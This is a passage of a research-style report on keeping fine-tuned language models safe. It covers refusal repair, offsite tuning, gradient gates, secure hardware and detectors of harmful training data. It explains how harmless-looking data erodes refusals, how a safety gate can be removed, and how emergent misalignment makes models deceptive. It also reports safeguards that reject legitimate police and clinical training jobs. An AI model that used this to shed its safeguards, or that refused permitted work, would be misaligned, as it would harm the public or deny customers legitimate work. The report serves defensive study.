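A provider can instead repair the model after the customer's training has finished. Guo and colleagues needed only ten refusals to do this, which suggests that it can be quick. The provider would also have to test the model on harmless requests and the customer's own task, because a model that refuses everything could otherwise seem repaired. AWS's adapters weakened refusals in a finished model with little loss of general ability, but AWS did not test whether a skill newly taught by a customer would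 survive strengthening them.

OpenAI's documentation leaves much of this work to the customer. It suggests using the categories the model failed to decide which examples to add before training again. When a run failed the safety test, Microsoft told customers to review their data and resubmit, and did not charge for the run.

Choosing a different stopping point in training might sometimes be an easier way to make a fine-tuned model safer. OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model after each of the last three epochs, mainly so that customers can go back to an earlier one if the model starts to memorize its training data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety often dipped in the first epoch or two and then recovered, so one of these copies may be safer than another while doing the task equally well.

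### Confidential data and refused jobs

A hospital that uses a fine-tuning service has to give the provider its training data and later send new records to the provider's servers, which it wouldn't have to do if it ran an open model itself.

Providers offer assurances about how they handle customers' data. AWS promises in *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* that proprietary data never leave its secure environment during customization. Microsoft ran its safety evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, and Thinking Machines Lab promises not to train its own models on customers' data.

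Even with such promises, some services' standard terms rule out hospital data. Thinking Machines Lab's terms forbid uploading legally protected data, including health information, so a hospital would need a separate agreement. They also limit the company's liability for most claims to the greater of $100 or the customer's fees for the past year. The cap has exceptions, such as gross negligence, but a hospital could still bear much of the cost if something went wrong.

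Services also turn away legitimate work. AWS acknowledges on its public sector blog that safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need. Its examples include police analysts reviewing threats and health workers processing notes from crisis interventions. A model may refuse these people's requests, and data screening can reject their data when they try to train one.

Ayala (2025) described such a case on Microsoft's support forum, in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*. Ayala's organization had approval to modify the content filters on models it deployed, and it wanted to train a classifier that needed violent material in its training data to work. The data check stopped the job, because the approval evidently did not apply to training. Ayala asked whether the approval could be applied to training, and the post has no answer. Approving a customer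 is useful only if later checks take the approval into account.

OpenAI's customers have complained of inconsistent decisions. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals , previously passed on exactly same dataset*, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses reported that a dataset that had passed the safety tests now failed them with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, users reported that OpenAI had rejected files they considered harmless, calling them unsafe without a clear explanation.

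These complaints show why an unexplained rejection is a problem for customers, who can't tell which examples to remove. But a detailed explanation would also help someone trying to get a harmful dataset past the check. The complaints are individual cases, so they don't show how often services reject legitimate jobs.

### What customers can still train in late 2026

Customers also depend on the provider's willingness to keep the service running, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, the company also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

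Existing fine-tuned models will work only as long as their base models do. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tuned either one on the last permitted day would have about a week to use the new model, unless OpenAI agreed to sell dedicated capacity for longer.

OpenAI's timeline gives no reason for the closure. Tessl, a software company, suggests that newer models reduce the need for fine-tuning, and notes that OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses as recently as 2025. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who quoted the closure email guessed that the company wanted to save money. Neither explanation involves safety, so the closure is not evidence that supervision failed.

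Some demand remains. davevoutila (2026) reported in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's official blog, that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models. Microsoft plans to let existing customers train GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027, and to run the resulting models until October 14, nine months after OpenAI's own shutdown date.

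The table lists what several services offer. The Microsoft entry covers Foundry, its platform for AI models.

| Service | Models that customers can train | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, for remaining customers | Use through OpenAI's servers |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini for existing customers; GPT-5 with approval; some open models | Use through Microsoft's cloud |
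| Amazon Bedrock | Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku, several Llama models; gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B by reinforcement | Use through Amazon's cloud |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Nova models, including early versions | A private model in the customer's AWS account |
| Tinker | Open models, including Kimi K2 | Weights the customer can download |

The services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all include training on examples of wanted responses, and all three companies have also offered reinforcement fine-tuning. Amazon's Nova Forge comes closest to what the Basque project needed, because customers can continue pretraining on large amounts of ordinary text. Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, describes the result as a private model that stays within the customer's AWS account. In late 2025, Microsoft added Ministral 3B, from the French developer Mistral, to the open models it offers.

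Most of the closed models on these lists are old. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4.1 with a GPT-6 model, but customers can't fine-tune the newer model on the platform that is closing. OpenAI is due to remove even GPT-5, which Microsoft's customers need approval to train, from its own service on December 11, 2026. For now, the supervised approach gives customers little opportunity to adapt the strongest closed models.

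Model retirement is a particular problem for research. The Yale laboratory that trained Gemma on cell data can share the weights, so others can repeat its drug predictions years later. A laboratory that had trained GPT-4.1 instead would lose its model when OpenAI shut down the original. Guo and colleagues could not have used an ordinary service for their study of how refusals fail, because they had to copy internal states from one model to another.

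Tinker avoids many of these problems by letting customers download the weights they train. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker opened to all customers in December 2025 and had added Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights. Thinking Machines Lab can end a customer's access at any time, but it normally allows 30 days to download the trained weights, unless the customer broke the terms. Customers can't download the company's own proprietary models unless it agrees in writing, and users of its free research service can't fine-tune them at all.

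Once a customer has downloaded the weights, Thinking Machines Lab can't monitor their use or withdraw them. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the weights it provides and modified versions, but the company would have to find out about a violation to enforce it. The company's screening is also less effective because a customer it rejects can download the same open model elsewhere and train it without supervision.

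## Customizing a model when part of it is withheld

A fine-tuning service requires a customer such as a hospital to hand over its records, while a developer that releases a model for download can't control what users do to it. Some designs try to avoid both problems by letting users train part of a model while withholding the rest. The owner can keep the withheld part on its own servers, lock it inside the released model, or send it encrypted to hardware that prevents users from copying it.

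### Offsite tuning

Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, proposed a way to fine-tune a model without the data leaving the user or the full weights leaving the owner. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The owner divides the stack into a few layers at each end, A₁ and A₂, and a large middle, E. The owner then makes a compressed middle, E*, by deleting layers at regular intervals. In OPT-1.3B, a Meta model with 24 layers, the researchers kept two layers at each end and cut the middle from 20 layers to 8. An owner with enough computing power can also train the compressed middle to imitate the original by minimizing

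(1/N) Σᵢ ‖E*(xᵢ) − E(xᵢ)‖²

where xᵢ is the internal state that enters the middle for the i-th of N samples of general text.

The user receives the end layers A₁ and A₂ and the compressed middle E*, which together form a small working model, and fine-tunes only the end layers on private data. Because the gradients pass through the compressed middle, they only approximate the full model's gradients. The user sends back the trained end layers, and the owner attaches them to the original middle.

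Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for success. The full model with the new end layers must beat the untuned model, or the tuning has no benefit. It must also beat the tuned compressed copy, or the user could use the copy without needing the owner's full model. Finally, it must come close to full fine-tuning, so that the user gives up little performance in exchange for privacy.

The 2023 results met these conditions on models that are very small by current standards. On eight question-answering tests, OPT-1.3B averaged 42.5% untuned and 49.9% after full fine-tuning. Offsite tuning reached 49.0%, and the tuned compressed copy reached 46.6%. The second condition barely held for two image models. Their compressed copies came within one percentage point of the full model on all six image datasets, so users would have had little reason to return anything.

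Later methods improved the compression. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleOT*, estimated how much each layer matters and replaced the less important ones with small trained networks. They also simplified some of the remaining weights, which made the copy less useful on its own. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, avoided training altogether. If compression changes the weights by δ, their method looks for the changes with the lowest value of

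‖Hδ‖₁ − λ(g · δ)

where g is the gradient of the loss, H is its matrix of second derivatives and λ sets the balance. The first term estimates how much the compression distorts the gradient, and the second how much it raises the loss. The ideal copy therefore predicts badly but still gives the end layers good gradients.

The table compares the three methods on OPT-1.3B, using average scores on the same eight tests.

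| Method | Untuned model | Tuned compressed copy | Full model with returned layers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original offsite tuning | 42.5% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| ScaleOT | 42.5% | 46.2% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| GradOT | 42.5% | 45.0% | 49.8% | 49.9% |

The gap is larger than average on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions that tests trainability better because the untuned model scored only 4.6%. Full fine-tuning raised this to 31.2%, GradOT to 29.2% and the original method to 26.2%. None of the three studies tested a task as demanding as teaching a model Basque, and their users could train only about a tenth of the weights.

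It is also unclear how well the approach works on large models. ScaleOT and GradOT both raised LLaMA-7B from 49.8% to 58.2%, but neither result was compared with full fine-tuning. The GradOT experiments stopped at 13 billion weights because the researchers lacked the resources to test a model with 70 billion. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that even a third of the middle layers of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would be too large for many users.

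Owners could also let users customize a model without sending them any layers. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) adapts a model using only its scores for possible next tokens. On tasks such as turning structured data into sentences, this worked almost as well as a low-rank adapter trained with access to the weights. The owner would have to reveal those scores, and would never see the customized answers if the user ran the final adjustment.

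### What offsite tuning does against harm

Xiao and colleagues designed offsite tuning to protect both the owner's property and the user's data, such as hospital records. The owner never receives the training examples, so it can't screen them for safety. It can still test the assembled model and monitor its use, as a fine-tuning service does. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that once training is over, defenders can only inspect and correct the result.

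If the owner attaches the returned layers without testing them, withholding the middle layers does nothing to keep the model safe. None of the three studies measured whether the returned layers made the full model more harmful, and no later study appears to have done so.

The closest evidence concerns people who download someone else's low-rank adapter and add it to their own model. Like the owner in offsite tuning, they can't see the training data. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) tested adapters for specialist fields on seven base models. Adapters trained without safety data raised the success rate of harmful requests to 69.8%, even though the training data could be entirely harmless. With safety data mixed in, the rate was 1.4%. Layers trained against a compressed copy might behave differently, but even an honest hospital could produce unsafe layers.

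An owner who finds a problem may be able to repair it without the user's data. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes storing a safety patch for each family of models and applying it to a fine-tuned model before deciding whether to release it. The proposal assumes attackers can reach the model only through ordinary chat or tools. That assumption fits offsite tuning, because the owner keeps the assembled model and nobody else can remove the patch.

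The user also keeps the compressed copy, which is in practice a small open-weight model that any recipient can fine-tune for harm. GradOT's tuned copy of LLaMA-7B averaged 52.1% on the eight tests, higher than the untuned original, mainly because the original scored zero on WebQuestions. A copy a few points weaker than the full model would probably write phishing emails just as well. The gap might matter more for expert biology, but these studies tested common sense, reading and general knowledge.

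### Gradient Immunity: a locked gate in a released model

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) release a model whose weights are mostly open to training, with a small fixed component after the last layer. This component is meant to stop harmful examples from changing the layers before it. Training works backward from the model's output, so a component at the end can block the gradient before it reaches those layers.

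To build the gate, the developer runs known harmful examples through the model and records the internal states h at the end. The developer then finds directions in which these states have no component and combines them into a fixed matrix W, so that hW = 0 for every harmful state. For example, if all the harmful states lay along the first of two axes, W would keep only the second coordinate. A harmful state (5, 0) would become (0, 0), and a harmless state (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

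The gate multiplies each state by a number that depends on W:

y = (hWhᵀ)h

Every term in the gradient of this operation contains hW or its mirror image hWᵀ, so the gradient vanishes for harmful states. A second fixed operation reverses the multiplication, which keeps the model's answers the same:

h = y(yWyᵀ)^(−1/3)

The mathematics does not produce the block by itself, however. If the second operation exactly undoes the first, the pair leaves every state unchanged, and by the chain rule it leaves every gradient unchanged too. Only when hW is exactly zero does this argument fail, and then the second operation can't recover the state. Huang and colleagues therefore add an explicit rule to the training software. It sets the gradient to zero whenever

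‖hW‖ / ‖h‖ ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold the developer fixes before release. In the two-axis example, this ratio is 0 for the harmful state and 0.8 for the harmless one. The real thresholds were between 0.0004 and 0.005.

#### Results

The researchers set τ high enough to block every harmful example they had, then fine-tuned the last five layers on 100 harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after this training, and the share of harmless examples whose gradients the gate let through.

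| Model and source of harmful examples | Before | After, no gate | After, with gate | Harmless examples passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmfulBench | 5% | 29% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmfulBench | 4% | 37% | 4% | 100% |
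| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 3.5% | 69% |

These results look perfect because the developer already had the attacker's data. For JailbreakBench and HarmfulBench, the researchers used the same 100 examples to build the gate and to attack the model. For BeaverTails, they chose the threshold using a second set of 100 examples, which also covered the attack. The gate blocked every gradient, so the layers learned nothing and the scores stayed the same. The experiments confirm that the gate blocks the data it is set to block, but they don't measure how well it would stop a new dataset. Huang and colleagues found that unfamiliar harmful examples from BeaverTails tended to have lower ratios than harmless ones, so some protection should carry over.

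A gate that covers more kinds of harm also blocks more useful training. On Qwen3-14B with BeaverTails, a gate that blocked 95% of harmful examples let through all the harmless ones when the researchers built it from about 200 harmful examples, but only a little over 60% of the harmless ones when they used 500.

When the gate blocks a harmless example, that example doesn't train the layers before the gate. In the strictest test on Llama, a customer would have lost 31% of the training data this way. The lost examples may also have been the most relevant ones, since those closest to the harmful examples are the most likely to fall below the threshold. Huang and colleagues didn't compare how well protected and unprotected models learned a useful task, so the pass rates are only indirect evidence of how well a protected model can be trained.

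Fine-tuning also shifts the internal states that the gate relies on. The researchers kept the gate's threshold fixed and continued training Qwen on harmless data unlike the examples they had used to set the threshold. At the learning rate of their main experiments, the gate still blocked every harmful example, but the share of harmless examples it passed fell from 79% to 59%. At a much higher learning rate, it passed every example, including the harmful ones.

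#### Whether users can remove the gate

All of this assumes that users can't train the model without the gate. Huang and colleagues exclude attacks that delete, bypass or replace it, arguing that these require much greater resources than ordinary fine-tuning. But the gate doesn't affect the model's answers, so the model would work equally well without it, and whoever downloads the weights normally chooses the training software. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, concludes that someone who controls the weights can remove any safeguard inside the model.

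Huang and colleagues suggest that developers could encrypt the gate or merge it with neighboring computations, so that removing it would require retraining. They tested merging by training a single block to imitate the combined computation, but they call the test preliminary and say the block doesn't yet cover the full range of internal states. Until someone shows that a locked component is hard to remove, Gradient Immunity mainly protects against accidents. A service that runs the training itself could use it more securely.

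### Enforcing the lock with secure hardware

Encryption is of little use if the user's computer has to decrypt the weights into ordinary memory to run them. A trusted execution environment avoids this by running the model in a protected area of the computer, where the hardware encrypts memory with keys that the machine's operator doesn't have. The hardware can also sign a record of the software it has loaded, which is called attestation. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) suggests distributing encrypted models that decrypt only inside such environments on certified servers. An owner could then unlock the weights only if the approved software, with its gate or data checks, was running.

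*Beyond Training* similarly argues that monitoring and output filters can each fail against someone who has retrained a model, but that attestation can still show which model is running. This helps only where someone, such as a cloud company or an owner holding the keys, requires the attestation record. A person running an ordinary open-weight model at home doesn't need to produce one.

#### The cost in speed

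On data-center hardware, this protection can now run with little loss of speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that it slowed NVIDIA's H100 processors by 4–8% when running language models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, and 30–40% with poorly configured software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, but they ran each workload on the same machine with the protection on and off.

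Customization requires training, which slowed down more. Training models of about 40 billion weights on eight processors took 10–13% longer, and 24% longer with a more compact number format, because the traffic between processors had to be encrypted. Slowdowns of this size would not stop a project like the Basque adaptation. Asad and Grunseid didn't test training across several machines, where the protection rules out the fastest kind of data transfer.

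Phones and laptops are much harder to protect because their secure areas are too small for a whole language model. *SecureInfer* (2025) keeps the sensitive parts in the secure area and sends the rest of the work to an ordinary graphics processor, but limited secure memory still restricts the size of its inputs. Other designs disguise the weights before they leave the secure area. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) criticizes the designers for calling these designs secure after showing only that a few obvious ways of reversing the disguise fail. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would need no secure area, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) notes that it is often too slow for language models that have to answer quickly.

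#### Physical access

The hardware is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech had used such access to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. The keys also let them defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's processors. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. Guards and locked doors can make up for this in a cloud data center, but when the owner ships a model to a customer's building, the person the hardware is meant to stop may have access to the server room.

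#### Models on customers' premises

Google already places closed models on customers' premises this way. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a product that runs Gemini inside protected virtual machines on the customer's hardware, which Google must certify. SC Media lists several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecom company KDDI among the early users. LaPan (2026) announced in *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* that Cirrascale would also offer the models on-premises, with healthcare organizations among the intended customers.

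These customers keep their data without Google giving up its weights. Google Cloud nevertheless recommends customizing models through retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to each request. It says this eliminates the need for fine-tuning. Retrieval could give a hospital's model the latest treatment guidelines, but it would be a poor substitute for the training behind the Basque project or the cell model.

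Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced that Google's cloud can use confidential computing to run and fine-tune models inside protected hardware, with enforceable privacy guarantees. A model owner could, in principle, run its data screening and safety tests inside that hardware too. The hospital could verify through attestation that the software released only a verdict, and the owner could check the training data for harm without reading any patient records. The owner would still need a check that can tell harmful training data from ordinary hospital notes.

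## Whether harmful training can be recognized from data, gradients or internal activity

A data check inside secure hardware and a selective barrier like SEAM's both depend on a measurable difference between harmful and useful training. If that difference exists, providers and developers can block harmful training without restricting other customers.

Researchers have looked for signs of harmful training in the text of the training examples, the gradients those examples produce, and the model's internal activity.

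### Reading the training data

The simplest detector is a content classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. A provider can also use a model judge, a general language model given written instructions for scoring harm. Both evaluate one example at a time and use no information about the model the customer wants to train.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, gave 400 answers from each of several training sets to Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4 and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. The table shows the share each model flagged.

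| Training data | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |
| False facts (most-flagged set) | 2.25% | 1.25% |

Llama Guard and the judge both caught most of the bad advice. Llama Guard also flagged nearly a fifth of the good medical advice and almost half of the prudent financial advice, because its category for specialized advice reacts to the topic. The judge flagged none of the good advice, so the number of false alarms on medical data depends heavily on which detector a provider chooses.

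The false-fact training sets are harder to recognize as harmful. Each consists of ordinary questions and answers that assume one false fact, such as that Britain voted in 2016 to stay in the European Union. Nothing in them is dangerous to read, yet training Qwen3.6-27B on some of them made it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Training on wrong answers to school mathematics problems had the same effect. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4% after training on slightly wrong solutions and over 60% after training on the most absurd ones.

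### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow data makes a model behave badly in areas the data never touched. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts that Jan Betley discovered it by chance, after fine-tuning a model on insecure code for another experiment and then asking it about its own alignment. Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether the content of training data predicts how training will change a model.

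The content of training data is a poor guide to whether it will cause broad misalignment. Betley's team also trained models on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, and those models did not become broadly misaligned. A classifier that detects only security flaws would flag both datasets. The data's format matters too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) identified web documents about villains and domination that seemed related to the misbehavior. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from their content did.

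Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught models the same false facts using two sets of training answers. One set came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. Models trained on it tended to assert the falsehood while their internal activity still marked it as false, and the stronger that internal signal was, the more they misbehaved elsewhere. Neither Llama Guard nor the GPT-4o judge could tell the two sets apart.

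A judge told to look for errors would probably catch the wrong mathematics. It would help less when a law firm updates a model after the law changes, because the firm's data would be correct but would contradict what the model had learned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think such updates carry the same risk, though they tested only updates containing false information.

The spread of bad behavior is easier to predict after training. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or flattering advice in one subject and tested them in others. If p₁ is the rate of bad answers in the training subject and p₂ the rate in another, the results fell close to the line

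Φ⁻¹(p₂) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p₁)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. The line explained at least 90% of the variation in p₂ for 14 pairs. For a model left out of the calculation, the median fell to 67% for unsafe advice. A provider could therefore test a customer's finished model in its own field and roughly estimate how it behaves elsewhere, but only after paying for the training.

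### Auditing the whole job

Checks on single examples miss some harmful fine-tuning jobs, so *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests a detector that examines the whole job. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training data and to the model before and after training, and asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited eight harmful models and five harmless ones 20 times each. The harmful models' training data had passed content moderation. The table shows the share of harmful jobs it caught when the researchers set the alarm threshold to allow a given rate of false alarms.

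| What the auditor could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The auditor learned much more from the training data and the trained model together than from either alone. It could form a suspicion from the data and then design a test for it, whereas a standard safety test often missed behavior that only a particular kind of request triggered. Combining ten audits also helped: using only the data and answers from the models, a second auditor that reviewed ten reports caught 49.4% of harmful fine-tuning jobs with no false alarms.

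The false-alarm rates are much less certain than they look, because a rate of 1% means one wrong alarm in 100 audits, and those audits covered only five harmless models. Some high scores for harmless jobs were also partly justified. A model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The Basque adaptation could well raise the same alarm, since its smaller model also gave more unsafe answers after training.

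### Comparing gradients

An example's gradient shows how training on it would change a particular model, which the text alone does not show. As in SEAM, the dot product of two examples' gradients estimates how much a small training step on one would lower the loss on the other. A detector can therefore compare a customer's examples with known harmful ones, even if they share no words.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this method to find out which harmless examples weaken refusals. They took ten harmful requests and computed the average gradient for harmful answers, g_harm, and for safe answers to the same requests, g_safe. They then scored each harmless example z by

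g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

so that a high score means that training on z should make harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely.

After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on the 100 highest-scoring examples from Alpaca, with anything openly malicious removed beforehand, it gave harmful answers to 66.5% of harmful requests. The rate was 13.0% after training on 100 random examples and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful ones. Training on the 100 lowest-scoring examples gave a rate of only 3.8%, so the score could identify both risky and safe data. It needed both of its terms to do this, because with g_harm alone, the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than the highest-scoring ones.

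Gradients take a lot of computation, and He and colleagues worked with small selections. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compressed gradients enough to score all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight data-center processors. They removed the fifth of the data whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe answers, and trained small models on the rest. An automated attack then succeeded 37% of the time against Qwen 3 1.7B, compared with 47.7% after training on all the data and 47.3% after a model judge chose which fifth to remove. The attack's success rate fell by 7 or 8 percentage points for two other models, and general abilities changed little.

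This gain is real but modest, apparently because the damage comes from much of the data. Guo and colleagues found that models lose their refusals even without the most conflicting examples. Removing 40% of the examples did not help, as the attack then succeeded against Llama 3.2 1B 39% of the time, slightly more often than with no filtering. The filter also removed 39% of a collection that includes examples of refusing harmful requests, which normally protect a model. A filter that always removes a fifth of the data would remove 100 of a customer's 500 clinic notes, whether or not any were harmful.

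Training data that causes emergent misalignment was also harder to recognize from gradients. Reddy and colleagues took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code, and measured how closely each example's gradient resembled the gradients of harmful answers from a misaligned model. The table gives the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. Guessing would give 0.5.

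| Model used to compute the gradients | Before training on insecure code | After training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

In Mistral, the signature was clear after the model became misaligned but absent before. In Qwen, it was weak even afterward. A signature that appears only after misalignment could help an investigator trace misbehavior to the data that caused it, but a provider deciding whether to accept a fine-tuning job has only the original model.

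A provider can also use gradients to correct training as it runs, without deciding whether the whole job is harmful. In its usual form, this technique, gradient surgery, compares the customer's gradient g with a gradient s computed from safety data. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g − ((g · s) / ‖s‖²) s, whenever g · s < 0

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested such a method on customer data that was mostly harmless, with 5% to 25% harmful examples. The average harmful score was 4.0%, compared with 49.4% after ordinary training. The correction slows training on any legitimate task that conflicts with it, as mixing in safety data does.

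### Measuring internal activity

As a model reads or writes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, the layer's internal state. In 2025, Anthropic published a way to find directions in these states that correspond to traits such as dishonesty, which it called persona vectors. The researchers prompted a model to display a trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference between the average internal states:

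v = average state with the trait − average state without it

To judge a training example before any training, a detector can compare the answer in the example with the answer the model would have given by itself:

shift = (state for the training answer − state for the model's own answer) · v

A large positive shift suggests that training on the example will push the model toward the trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that the Anthropic work showed persona vectors can identify data that will give a model a particular persona.

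Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that persona vectors detected false facts that content filters had missed, but they also found limits to the method. Within each of four subjects, the dishonesty score tended to rise as the training answers became more wrong. But subjects started from different levels, and across all of them the score had almost no relationship to how misaligned the model became, so a provider could not use one dishonesty threshold for every customer. Scores for overconfidence and Machiavellianism were more closely related to misalignment across subjects. Most trait scores were similar for the two ways of teaching a false fact, although one way did much more damage. Sycophancy was consistently higher in the more damaging set, but the researchers suspect that this reflects how they instructed the model that wrote the answers.

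*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to refusals. It found a "compliance" direction by comparing a model's internal states for harmful answers and for refusals to 100 harmful requests, then scored harmless training examples by how far they shifted those states along it. The highest and lowest scores predicted the effect of training very accurately. In one test, Llama-3-8B originally answered 12.8% of harmful requests. It answered 91% after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and 2% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones.

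They then tried a more practical task, removing the riskiest fifth of 10,000 examples and training on the rest. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered in the same test.

| Model and training data | Before training | All data | Filtered by He and colleagues' gradients | Filtered by DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 17.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 78.5% | 60.0% |
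| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 52.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 60.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 56.5% | 51.3% |

DataShield did better than gradients in every case, but filtering with it never fully preserved the original model's safety. On Dolly, the filtered models still answered about half of the harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in compliance to the cumulative effect of all the examples, which would explain why a score can rank examples well and still not isolate a small harmful subset to remove.

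The studies also disagree about which kinds of harmless data are risky, so a hospital could not use their findings to write safer training data. The highest-scoring examples in He and colleagues' study were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found more risk in open-ended questions with long answers. Reddy and colleagues' filter tended to remove simple programming tasks and arithmetic word problems, though they call these patterns only suggestive.

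#### Comparing the model before and after training

The strongest result for detecting harmful training from internal activity comes from comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) measured how far training had shifted the model's internal states on a few dozen prompts, after filtering out changes that reflected only writing style. The training data were medical advice, of which 1% to 20% was harmful. The measured shift perfectly separated contaminated models from clean ones even at 1%, while a method based on the models' answers detected nothing below 7.5%. Training on a harmless legal persona did not trigger detection.

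The signature separated good from bad data within medicine and did not react to a harmless change of style, as a useful signature should. But the main tests used a model with only 0.5 billion weights. For a model with 1.7 billion, Parekh estimated that the method could reliably detect contamination only once it reached about 4.5%. The method also needs a clean fine-tuned model for comparison, and a provider may not have one for an unusual task.

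Fine-tuning can also make a detector that worked on the original model less reliable. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested a simple classifier that uses a model's internal states to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. After harmful fine-tuning, the classifier still ranked most harmful requests above harmless ones, but at its original alarm threshold it was right at most 60% of the time in 49 of 72 tests. The same data can also affect a model differently depending on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which low-rank training on insecure code activated a misaligned persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not.

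### How often an alarm would be right

Even a detector that is rarely wrong can produce mostly false alarms if harmful jobs are rare. If π is the share of jobs that are harmful, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless jobs that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 293 jobs. Only 95 of those, or 32%, would be harmful, and the other 198 would belong to legitimate customers.

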